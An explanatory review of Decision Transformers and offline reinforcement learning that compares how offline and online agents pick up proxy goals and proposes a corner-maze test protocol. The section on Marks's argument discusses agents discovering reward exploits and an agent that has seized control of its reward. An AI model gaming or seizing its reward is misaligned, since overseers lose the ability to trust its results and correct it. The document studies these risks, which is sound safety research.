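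The network's design can also weaken the requested return's effect on behavior. In a task with a four-legged robot, the Decision Transformer exceeded every requested return. The robot didn't slow down even as the return-to-go fell below zero. Tanaka and colleagues found that the network's first layer gave most of its weight to the states and very little to the returns-to-go. A redesigned network that processed the returns separately reduced the average error from 23.2 to 3.5. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026) reports that giving the model its whole history of returns-to-go is unnecessary and harms performance.

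*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) tests requests across the whole standard scoring range, including returns that some datasets may not contain. Yang and Zhang run the model 30 times for each request and calculate the root mean squared difference between requested and achieved scores. Over nine datasets, the average error was 21.39 for the Decision Transformer and 9.01 for their own method, which penalizes a model in training if a higher request leads to an action with a lower estimated value.

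A large error on this test can mean that the model can't reach high returns or that it ignores the requested return. On the varied HalfCheetah recordings, the Decision Transformer's best score was 36.6 and its error was 30.93. If the requests run evenly from 0 to 100, a model that matched every request up to 36.6 and then levelled off would have an error of about 29. A model that scored 36.6 whatever the request would have an error of about 32. These errors are nearly the same, but a plot of achieved against requested return easily separates the two cases. Yang and Zhang's plots show almost no response to the request in HalfCheetah.

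Two methods that train the model towards actions with high estimated value followed requests even less closely, with average errors of 34.22 and 32.81. Yang and Zhang explain that these methods often push for the highest value regardless of the request. Such an agent could appear to have its own goal of earning reward.

When the requested return is outside the range of the data, the formula for the ideal model divides by zero, because no recording has that return. A real network's behaviour then depends on how it extrapolates. Chen and colleagues found that it sometimes extrapolates well. In the Atari game Seaquest, requests above the best recorded return led to higher scores than any in the data. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that training does not constrain how a network responds to requests outside the data. An odd response to such a request is therefore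 poor evidence of a hidden goal.

### Telling these failures from a learned proxy

Three tests help, and each changes something different: the request, the training method, or the luck.

| Cause | Raise or lower the request | Imitate the recordings without returns | Rerun with new chance events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned proxy | Reaches the proxy more often at high requests | Reaches it less often | Still reaches it |
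| Recorders' habit | Behaviour stays the same | Behaves the same way | Behaves the same way |
| Luck or weak opponents | Higher requests can lower the true return | Makes the risky choice less often | The high return disappears |
| Ignored request | Return hardly changes | Earns a similar return | Return hardly changes on average |

These patterns are typical but have exceptions. For example, if every recorder went to the corner, a model that only imitates would go there too, and the evaluator would need a level that distinguishes a habit from a proxy.

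Varying the requested return takes less compute than the other tests because it needs no retraining. The test should include both low and high requests. A mouse that has learned to associate the corner with reward should go there when the user requests a high return and avoid it when the user requests a low one. A mouse that goes to the corner whatever return the user requests may have picked up a habit or be ignoring the request.

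Comparing against imitation requires training at least one more model on the same recordings without the returns. In the gambling game, plain imitation takes each action a third of the time and averages −2.17, while requesting a return of 5 yields an average of −5. When requesting more reward produces less than plain imitation does, it is a sign that the best recordings were lucky.

Chen and colleagues also tried imitating only the recordings with the highest returns. On eight datasets from simulated robots, imitating the best tenth of the data scored an average of 56.7, compared with 56.1 for the Decision Transformer and 39.5 for imitating everything. In these tasks, asking the Decision Transformer for a high return worked much like imitating only the best recordings. The Decision Transformer did far better in some Atari games, where there was less data. In Breakout it scored 267.5, compared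 with 28.5 for imitating the best tenth and 138.9 for imitating everything. It had apparently also learned something useful from the lower-scoring recordings.

One test that follows from Paster and colleagues' theorem is to rerun the chance events. An evaluator saves the simulator just before a decision, repeats the decision many times with new random draws, and lets the agent respond to whatever happens next. A large gamble that once earned 5 will average −5 over the reruns. In a board game, the evaluator can change the opponent's replies instead. By contrast, a mouse that has learned to seek the corner will still end up there after the draws change. The test needs a simulator. With only recordings, the evaluator has to compare episodes in which similar decisions had different luck.

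### Inside a small Decision Transformer

Joseph Bloom's *Decision Transformer Interpretability* (2023) looked inside a very small network to trace how the requested return changes its behaviour. The network had to cross a grid to a green goal square while obstacles moved at random. It earned up to 1 point for reaching the goal, with less for slower routes, and lost 1 point if it hit a wall or an obstacle, which also ended the episode. It was trained on recordings of an agent learning the task with PPO.

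| Requested return | Avoids walls | Avoids obstacles | Avoids the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.9 | Yes | Yes | No |

The model met all three of these requests fairly well. It was less accurate for returns between them. When asked for 0.3, it tended to earn closer to 0.8, probably because the recordings contained few low positive returns.

At a request of −1, hitting a wall would have worked as well as hitting an obstacle, yet the model still avoided walls. The network's structure helps explain this. Information about the request can affect the action only through two components called attention heads, but the network's first processing of the grid already favours some actions over others. Bloom calculated how the square directly ahead affects the preference for moving forward over turning right:

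$$0.27\times\text{object code}-0.742\times\text{colour code}$$

A wall has object code 2 and colour code 5, which give −3.17, a strong push away. An obstacle has codes 6 and 2, which give 0.14, and the goal has codes 8 and 1, which give 1.42. Wall avoidance is therefore built in before the request can have any effect.

Bloom then disabled components one at a time by replacing each one's output with its average. Disabling one attention head made the model walk into the goal from above when the request was −1, and disabling the other made it hit obstacles when the request was 0.9. Approaching the goal from the left depended on a different part of the network, so the model used at least two separate mechanisms to avoid the goal.

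The object codes also caused a failure that could be mistaken for a learned aversion to the goal. An obstacle is coded as 6 and the goal as 8, so the network treated them as similar, and early versions avoided both. Training more often on the last step of each episode fixed this. The finished model also tended to go clockwise round the grid. Bloom attributed this unrequested habit to the PPO agent having succeeded that way in the recordings.

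Bloom describes the analysis as a proof of concept. The network had one layer, took only the current step as input and lacked several standard parts, which made it much easier to interpret than a normal transformer. The green goal square also never moved from its corner, so the model's behaviour could not show whether it had learned to go to the square or to the corner.

### Would reward hacking spread more slowly?

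Sam Marks (2022) argues in *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* that a Decision Transformer may be less likely to find new ways to exploit a flawed reward if it mostly reproduces recorded behaviour. An optimizer searches for whatever scores highest, however strange. A model conditioned on a high reward is instead meant to imitate the recorded behaviour that scored well. If nobody knocked over a vase in the recordings, the model is unlikely to do so, even if the reward function ignores vases.

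An offline sequence model can't do much better than the best performers in its training data. One remedy is to let the model act, add its own episodes to the data and keep training it, as the online decision transformer does. Exploits can then enter the data. Marks expects them to spread gradually, giving people time to step in, because an exploit still looks unusual when the model first finds it.

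How gradually depends on the request, and Marks considers three ways to choose it:

- Request a fixed reward that would be good enough.
- Request a reward in, say, the top 5 per cent of those seen so far. Marks favours this version.
- Sample episodes with a strong bias towards high reward.

With the strongest bias Marks discusses, the probability of an episode τ is proportional to

$$\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{R(\tau)}$$

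where π₀(τ) is its probability under plain imitation and R(τ) is its reward. The same policy results from maximizing average reward minus a penalty for departing from π₀. This is much closer to direct optimization, and Marks trusts it less. If one episode in 10,000 contains an exploit worth 15 points more than the others, the model would choose the exploit 99.7 per cent of the time.

The main dispute in the replies was over the top-5-per-cent rule. Marks imagines a model with a memory of 10,000 episodes that happens to find an exploit once. The top 5 per cent contains 500 episodes, and 499 of them don't use the exploit. A model that always used the exploit would predict those 499 very badly, so training should make the exploit only slightly more likely.

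A commenter replied that a single example of an exploit can be enough for the model to adopt it. If rewards have clustered around 100 and one episode earns 10,000, the model learns that far higher rewards exist. It may then raise its estimate of a top-5-per-cent reward and switch to the exploit at once. Marks answered that a program would calculate the top 5 per cent from the stored episodes, so the model's own estimate would not matter. Marks added that the model learns to imitate past episodes that earned the requested reward, not to maximize its chance of getting that reward.

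Marks is right about a model that predicts its recordings accurately, but the protection comes from the rule for choosing requests. If a user asked the same model for 10,000, the only matching episode would be the one containing the exploit, and an ideal model would use that exploit immediately.

An exploit that spreads gradually can still spread quickly. Suppose the model matches its top 500 episodes exactly, updates after every episode, and always earns more from the exploit than from honest play. After the first exploit, the next episode has a 1 in 500 chance of containing another, then 2 in 500, and so on. On average, the exploit rate takes about 2,200 episodes to reach 10 per cent but only about 1,150 more to reach 100 per cent. People would have around 50 examples to notice before the rapid phase, which is a real advantage only if someone is checking.

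The same commenter raised the harder problem that an agent that has seized control of its reward might deliver exactly the requested amount every time, while honest play sometimes overshoots or falls short. The formula for the ideal model favours whichever action most reliably preceded the requested return, so requesting a modest return doesn't rule out an exploit that is already in the data.

Another objection is that actions that each look human can add up to a plan no human would follow. The model may also behave erratically if it drifts into a situation the recorders avoided, such as standing right beside the vase. Marks agreed that unfamiliar situations remain a problem, but noted that language and image models often produce normal-looking output even when given gibberish. Continued training doesn't remove the problem of luck. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) cites counterexamples in which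 return-conditioned agents trained online diverge in stochastic environments.

Marks calls the argument a suggestive sketch and proposes experiments to test it. One experiment would train a model on recordings of good behaviour in small grid worlds, including one where an agent that should water tomatoes can put a bucket on its head instead. It would then train the model on its own episodes and count how many pass before the bucket trick becomes common, compared with agents trained by other methods. Another experiment would check whether the model discovers a known exploit for unlimited points in the Atari game Q*bert. A commenter suggested adding artificial exploits to NetHack, a difficult dungeon game where imitating human players is a sensible way to start.

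## Comparing offline and online agents under the same test

If offline agents mostly reproduce recorded behaviour, as Marks argues, they should find fewer new ways to exploit a flawed reward than online agents do. This is hard to test fairly because an offline agent learns from the recorded actions as well as their rewards, so it can behave well or badly for reasons that have little to do with the reward.

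### Offline training on the wrong reward

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 offline agents, many of them on rewards that were useless or misleading. In standard sets of recordings, they replaced the reward at every step with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the true reward multiplied by −1. They then scored the agents on the original task.

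The recordings included 15 sets from three simulated running robots: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, and HalfCheetah. Two of the five algorithms, ATAC and PSPI, are provably *pessimistic*, meaning they predict bad outcomes for actions the recordings don't cover. The table shows ATAC's scores on three of the sets, on a scale where random actions score about 0 and an expert about 100.

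| Recordings | Plain imitation | ATAC, true reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, one mediocre agent | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, an agent's early training | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| HalfCheetah, mediocre and expert agents | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

In the first row, ATAC did better with every wrong reward than with the true one, and far better than an agent that simply imitated the recordings. PSPI also did well there, scoring 88 to 93 with the wrong rewards. In the other two rows, both algorithms did best with the true reward. CQL, which is also designed to be cautious, did much worse. On recordings of a mediocre Walker2d agent, it scored 81.4 with the true reward and between 1 and 15 with the wrong ones.

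The Decision Transformer needs separate consideration because it has no built-in pessimism and is not trained to maximize reward. Li and colleagues gave it a target return drawn from the top tenth of the recorded returns, calculated with whichever rewards they had used in training.

| Recordings | Decision Transformer, true reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, one mediocre agent | 62.4 | 63.5 | 63.3 | 62.6 |
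| Hopper, an agent's early training | 84.0 | 60.7 | 67.8 | 68.8 |
| HalfCheetah, mediocre and expert agents | 78.8 | 81.1 | 79.6 | 78.3 |

Excluding the expert recordings, where imitation is enough, a wrong reward lowered the Decision Transformer's score by more than 5 points on only one of 12 datasets, compared with eight for ATAC. On the robot-arm tasks, the Decision Transformer always succeeded at opening a door and never at picking an object from a bin, whichever rewards it had trained on.

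The HalfCheetah result suggests that the Decision Transformer's apparent robustness came from ignoring its requested return. With negated rewards, the slowest tenth of the recorded runs have the top tenth of returns. A model that met a request for a return in that range would have run at the pace of the mediocre agent, whose recorded runs average only 40.7, or slower. The Decision Transformer scored 78.3, almost the same as when Li and colleagues asked it for a fast run.

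The zero-reward results also show that comparing a Decision Transformer with plain imitation can overstate how much the reward contributed. If every reward is zero, every return-to-go is zero too, so the Decision Transformer can only imitate. It still scored 60.7 on the Hopper training history, against 26.7 for plain imitation. One possible reason is that its input includes up to 20 recent steps, which may reveal which stage of the recorded agent's training it should continue.

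Two details of the experiment make the wrong-reward results less surprising. Li and colleagues edited the recordings with wrong rewards to remove the steps in which Hopper and Walker2d fell over, because otherwise an agent could have stayed within the recorded behaviour by falling. This edit gave the algorithms some information about the task. On recordings of a Hopper acting at random, ATAC scored 5.6 with the true reward and 22.6 with zero rewards, but removing the falls raised its true-reward score to 18.8. The researchers also tuned every algorithm except the Decision Transformer separately for each kind of reward, using scores on the true task, which designers with only a wrong reward would not have.

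### Survival instinct and data bias

Li and colleagues use a small gridworld to explain why the pessimistic algorithms succeed. It contains a key, worth 1 point, and lava, worth -1. In the recorded training data, runs ended as soon as they touched the lava, and the others continued to a time limit. An agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. A pessimistic algorithm learned to reach the key whether the rewards in its training data were zero, random or negated, while an agent that imitated the recorded runs failed.

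Suppose, for example, that the algorithm plans 20 steps ahead and gives a reward of −2, lower than any recorded reward, to every step missing from the recordings.

| Recorded run | Steps available | Value with zero rewards | Value with negated rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touches the lava | 3 | −34 | −33 |
| Wanders until the time limit | 10 | −20 | −20 |
| Reaches the key and stays | 20 | 0 | −1 |

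With negated rewards, touching the lava earns a point and reaching the key costs one, but the penalty for missing steps outweighs both. The algorithm goes to the key because that is where the recordings don't run out. Li and colleagues call this tendency to stay within the recordings a *survival instinct*. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves

$$\max_{\pi}V^{\tilde R}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V^{c}(\pi)\leq 0$$

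where R̃ is the reward in the recordings, right or wrong, and c is 1 for any action that the recordings do not contain in that state and 0 for the rest. The constraint limits the agent to policies that stay within the data.

Whether staying within the recordings helps an offline agent depends on the data. The recordings have a *positive bias* if policies that stay within them and do well on the recorded reward also do well on the intended goal. In Hopper, an episode ends when the robot falls, so long recordings tend to be good ones, and staying within the data means staying upright. Every HalfCheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps however well the robot runs, so length doesn't indicate quality, and the wrong rewards did more harm there.

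Li and colleagues estimate the bias by training an algorithm on all three wrong rewards and taking the worst result:

$$\text{estimated bias}=\frac{J^{*}}{\max\{J^{*}-\min(J_{\text{zero}},J_{\text{random}},J_{\text{negated}}),\,0\}}$$

where J* is an estimate of the best possible true return. If J* is 100, ATAC's results give 11.8 for the mediocre Hopper recordings and 1.7 for the mixed HalfCheetah ones. The Decision Transformer's results give 2.7 and 4.6, which reverses the order. The estimate therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the recordings, and a model that ignores its requested return can make the recordings look more helpful than they are.

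The paper contrasts this with online learning, where exploration takes the agent into situations that no recorded data would include, so the reward must be correct in those situations too. An online agent trained on Hopper's negated reward would presumably learn to fall over immediately, because falling ends the penalties. Li and colleagues did not test this, since they trained only offline agents.

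### When the recordings supply the goal

These results make the earlier scores for diagnosing a proxy goal harder to interpret. If a mouse trained offline goes to the cheese in distinguishing levels, the reward may have taught it to, or the mice in the recordings may have gone there too. An evaluator can tell these explanations apart by retraining the agent on the same recordings with every reward set to zero. If the retrained agent also goes to the cheese, the original result is weak evidence of how the algorithm uses a reward.

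Biased recordings can also leave an offline agent pursuing a bad goal, even when the reward is correct. Suppose that in every recording with the cheese away from the corner, the mouse ran to the corner anyway. These runs earned no reward, but none of them shows a route to the cheese, so a pessimistic agent that stays close to the recordings will also end up in the corner. An online agent with the same reward could at least find the cheese by accident. Li and colleagues warn that when the data's bias conflicts with what users want, even the right reward will not produce the right behaviour, and that relabelling the data with a different reward cannot easily correct such a bias.

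Staying within the data could also protect against reward hacking if designers delete every recorded exploit. In a related experiment, Li and colleagues removed all the unsafe steps from 16 sets of recordings for simulated robots, then trained ATAC on what was left. The resulting agents kept within the safety limit in nine of the 16 tasks, but in the four tasks that involved circling, they exceeded it by a factor of about 3 to 6. Deleting bad behaviour from the data therefore did not reliably prevent it, though the circling tasks may just be hard, since other algorithms struggled with them too.

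### Comparisons of skill on new levels

In *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) come closest to a direct comparison of offline and online agents. They trained PPO agents online on 200 levels of each of the 16 Procgen games, recorded a million steps of the finished agents' play, and trained six offline methods on the recordings. On average, every offline method did worse than PPO on both the training levels and 100 new ones. Plain imitation did best of the six. The table gives average returns out of 10 for three of them.

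| Method | CoinRun, training levels | CoinRun, new levels | Maze, training levels | Maze, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 9.48 | 8.26 | 9.00 | 4.46 |
| Decision Transformer | 9.42 | 8.08 | 8.74 | 3.88 |
| CQL | 8.58 | 7.22 | 7.34 | 3.04 |

These numbers measure only skill, because the tests used ordinary CoinRun levels, with the coin at the far right. The Decision Transformer's 8.08 therefore doesn't show whether it was seeking the coin.

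PPO also had more experience to learn from than the offline methods. It trained on 25 million steps of its own play, including its mistakes, while the offline methods had a million steps from a fully trained agent. Quantity alone does not explain the gap, because ten million recorded steps from the same 200 levels helped only slightly. Spreading a million steps over more levels, up to 100,000, helped much more. However, Mediratta and colleagues trained a new PPO agent on each larger set of levels before recording it, so the recordings may have improved because the recorded agents handled new levels better.

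When Mediratta and colleagues trained and tested agents on the same level, the offline methods matched PPO in most games. The offline methods therefore seem to struggle with learning from many levels at once and applying the result to new ones. Park et al. (2024) similarly conclude in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* that offline agents often fall short because their policies generalize poorly to states outside the training data. They suggest using recordings that cover more situations, even if the play in them is worse.

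The Decision Transformer's maze results fit that suggestion. When Mediratta and colleagues added play from a half-trained agent to the training data, the Decision Transformer's return fell from 8.74 to 5.90 on the training levels but rose from 3.88 to 5.50 on new levels. CQL's return on new levels fell from 3.04 to 1.97, so the added play does not help every method. Wider coverage also has a drawback if the reward is flawed, because Li and colleagues found that offline agents depended more on the reward when the recordings were varied. Recordings that help an agent cope with new mazes may also expose it to more ways to exploit a bad reward.

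Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, studied how pessimism affects generalization, using a simulated two-jointed arm that has to bring its hand to the centre of a circle. In training, the shoulder was at one of four points a quarter-turn apart, and in testing it could be anywhere on the circle. They trained networks to copy value estimates that they had deliberately made too low. When the underestimates were the same at all four points, the test return stayed at 0.99 even with errors about ten times the largest possible return. When the underestimates differed between the points, errors of up to 1 left the training return at a perfect 1.0 but cut the test return to 0.68.

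An offline agent can be more pessimistic about situations that its recordings cover less well. In a second experiment, Weltevrede and colleagues recorded the arm from only one of the four points and trained agents with the offline algorithm IQL. Penalizing the network whenever rotating the scene changed its output raised the test return from 0.49 to 0.98 with expert recordings, and from 0.32 to 0.85 with poor ones. These results are also about skill, but they suggest how an offline mouse could come to favour a corner because its recordings cover that corner best. The same remedy would work in a maze only if the designers had already guessed that location was the proxy and knew it should not matter.

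It is also unclear whether a Decision Transformer is the right offline agent to compare with PPO. *When Should We Prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues, 2023) found that it scored much higher than CQL on the running robots when all the reward arrived at the end of an episode (76.6 against 40.8), but lower when reward arrived at every step. *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Omori, Dong and Ross, 2025) repeated the end-of-episode tests with a simpler method that imitates only the best tenth of the recordings. This method scored higher than the Decision Transformer on seven of nine datasets and averaged 78.2 against 75.4, with about half as many parameters and a third of the training time. The difference in scores is small compared with the variation between runs, so the two methods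 are better described as about equal. Neither study tested its agents for proxy goals.

### A proposed protocol

No published study appears to have put a Decision Transformer and an online agent through the same test for goal misgeneralization. This section proposes such a test, which nobody has yet run.

The corner maze of Abdel Sadek and colleagues is a good setting because a program can calculate the best return exactly. Nothing in it happens by chance once the level is fixed, so lucky recordings can't mislead the Decision Transformer. The experimenter would discard levels where walls seal off the cheese or the corner, and then:

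1. Generate two lists of training levels. In one, the cheese is always in the corner. In the other, it is somewhere else in 1 per cent of levels.
2. Train PPO online on each list, with a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese.
3. Make three sets of recordings on each list. One comes from a program that always takes the shortest path to the cheese. In another, half the runs go to the cheese and half to the corner, wherever the cheese is. The last is the complete record of PPO's own training, including its failures.
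4. Train a Decision Transformer, a pessimistic algorithm and plain imitation on each set, and add imitation of the best tenth of the runs.
5. Retrain every agent, including PPO, with zero, random and negated rewards. The recordings must mark the end of an episode in the same way each time, because that mark can itself give away the goal.
6. Compare agents that have similar true returns on new ordinary levels, then calculate the four scores from the corner maze for each agent.
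7. Run the Decision Transformer with several requested returns, from zero to the best possible, to separate a learned proxy from a habit or an ignored request.

PPO will probably be the most skilful agent, so matching returns means using a version saved earlier in its training. That version's behaviour may not yet reflect a stable goal, so the experimenter should also report results for the finished agent. The experimenter should not use distinguishing levels to choose settings or saved versions, since that would give the agents indirect access to the test.

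Almost all successful runs earn similar returns, which makes it hard to tell whether the model follows the return requested of it. With a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.999, a 10-step route earns 0.991 and a 40-step route earns 0.962. A small penalty for each move, applied to all the agents, would spread the returns out enough to test this.

The offline agents also need training data from several recorded agents. Twenty Decision Transformers trained on one PPO agent's history all inherit that agent's habits, so they provide much less evidence than twenty independent runs would. It would be better to train four models on each of five PPO agents' histories and treat the histories as the independent samples. PPO also normally uses a different kind of network from a Decision Transformer. Training one PPO agent with a transformer would show whether a difference comes from the network or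 the training method.

### What each result would mean

If the cheese was always in the corner, the rewards fit the goals of reaching the cheese and reaching the corner equally well, for both PPO and the offline agents. That half of the experiment therefore compares the agents' inductive biases. The levels with the cheese elsewhere test whether an agent uses evidence against the proxy.

| Result in distinguishing levels | Interpretation |
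|---|---|
| PPO goes to the corner, and the Decision Transformer trained on shortest paths goes to the cheese | The recordings may have supplied the goal. Check the model trained on PPO's history |
| PPO goes to the cheese, and the Decision Transformer trained on PPO's history goes to the corner | The offline method makes worse use of the same experience |
| An offline agent behaves the same way after training with zero rewards | Its apparent goal comes from the recordings |
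| An agent reaches neither target | It probably lacks skill, or it is pursuing something nobody scored |

The recordings with runs to both targets are the best test of whether reward influences the agent. Half of the mice in these recordings went to the corner, which earned them nothing when the cheese was elsewhere. Plain imitation should copy both kinds of run, while a Decision Transformer conditioned on a high return should copy only the runs that reached the cheese. If the Decision Transformer still goes to the corner half the time, the reward labels had no effect.

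Lack of skill could also make offline agents look safer than they are. Suppose PPO reaches its target in 95 of 100 ordinary levels and a Decision Transformer in 50. In 100 distinguishing levels, PPO goes to the corner 80 times and the Decision Transformer 42 times. The Decision Transformer appears about half as likely to pursue the proxy, but dividing each agent's corner count by its successes in ordinary levels gives 84 per cent for both. This correction is rough, which is why it is better to compare agents of similar skill.

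The Decision Transformer may do better than PPO when trained on the shortest-path recordings, because it gets an error for every move it predicts wrongly. PPO loses very little reward by always going to the corner if the cheese is rarely anywhere else. If the Decision Transformer's training error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the recorded move, the error is 4.6 at a probability of 1 per cent and 0.01 at 99 per cent. Confident mistakes in a few rare levels could therefore have a large effect on its training. But this advantage depends on having recordings in which the mouse goes to the cheese, since recordings of corner-seeking mice would reinforce the wrong moves just as strongly.

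To adapt the protocol to reward hacking, the experimenter would add a square that gives 2 points and ends the episode without any cheese, then make recordings in which none, 1 per cent or 10 per cent of the mice step on it. PPO should find the square by exploring. If an offline agent trained without any examples doesn't step on the square, that would show only that the exploit was missing from its data. The 1 per cent recordings, with a range of requests, are a better test of Marks's claim that exploits spread slowly.

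### Between offline and online

Fine-tuning a Decision Transformer online gives an intermediate case. The experimenter would start with a model that goes to the corner and continue training it on its own episodes in new levels, testing it periodically on a fixed set of distinguishing levels. A PPO agent that also goes to the corner would train on the same new levels. The number of episodes each needs before it reliably reaches the cheese would measure how strongly the old goal persists under further training.

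The model may learn little from its own episodes at first. If it always runs to the corner, every episode with the cheese elsewhere earns zero. Training on those episodes associates the corner with a return of zero in such levels but gives no example of what earns 1. When the user asks for 1, the model has to extrapolate and may wander. A fall in corner visits would then look like progress even though the model had not learned to seek the cheese, so the experimenter has to track both returns. Adding a few shortest-path recordings at this stage would show whether the model lacked examples or was still pursuing its old goal.

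Training inside a world model is another intermediate case, because the agent acts and learns from the results without interacting with the real environment. Güzel and colleagues start every imagined episode from a recorded situation. If the cheese is in the corner in all of them, the agent will get no practice with cheese anywhere else unless the world model moves it by mistake. An agent trained this way on PPO's history could be compared with a Decision Transformer trained on the same history. If only the Decision Transformer went to the corner instead of to the cheese, practice would seem to matter even without new information about the real mazes. If both did, the more likely cause would be the lack of recorded situations with the cheese elsewhere.
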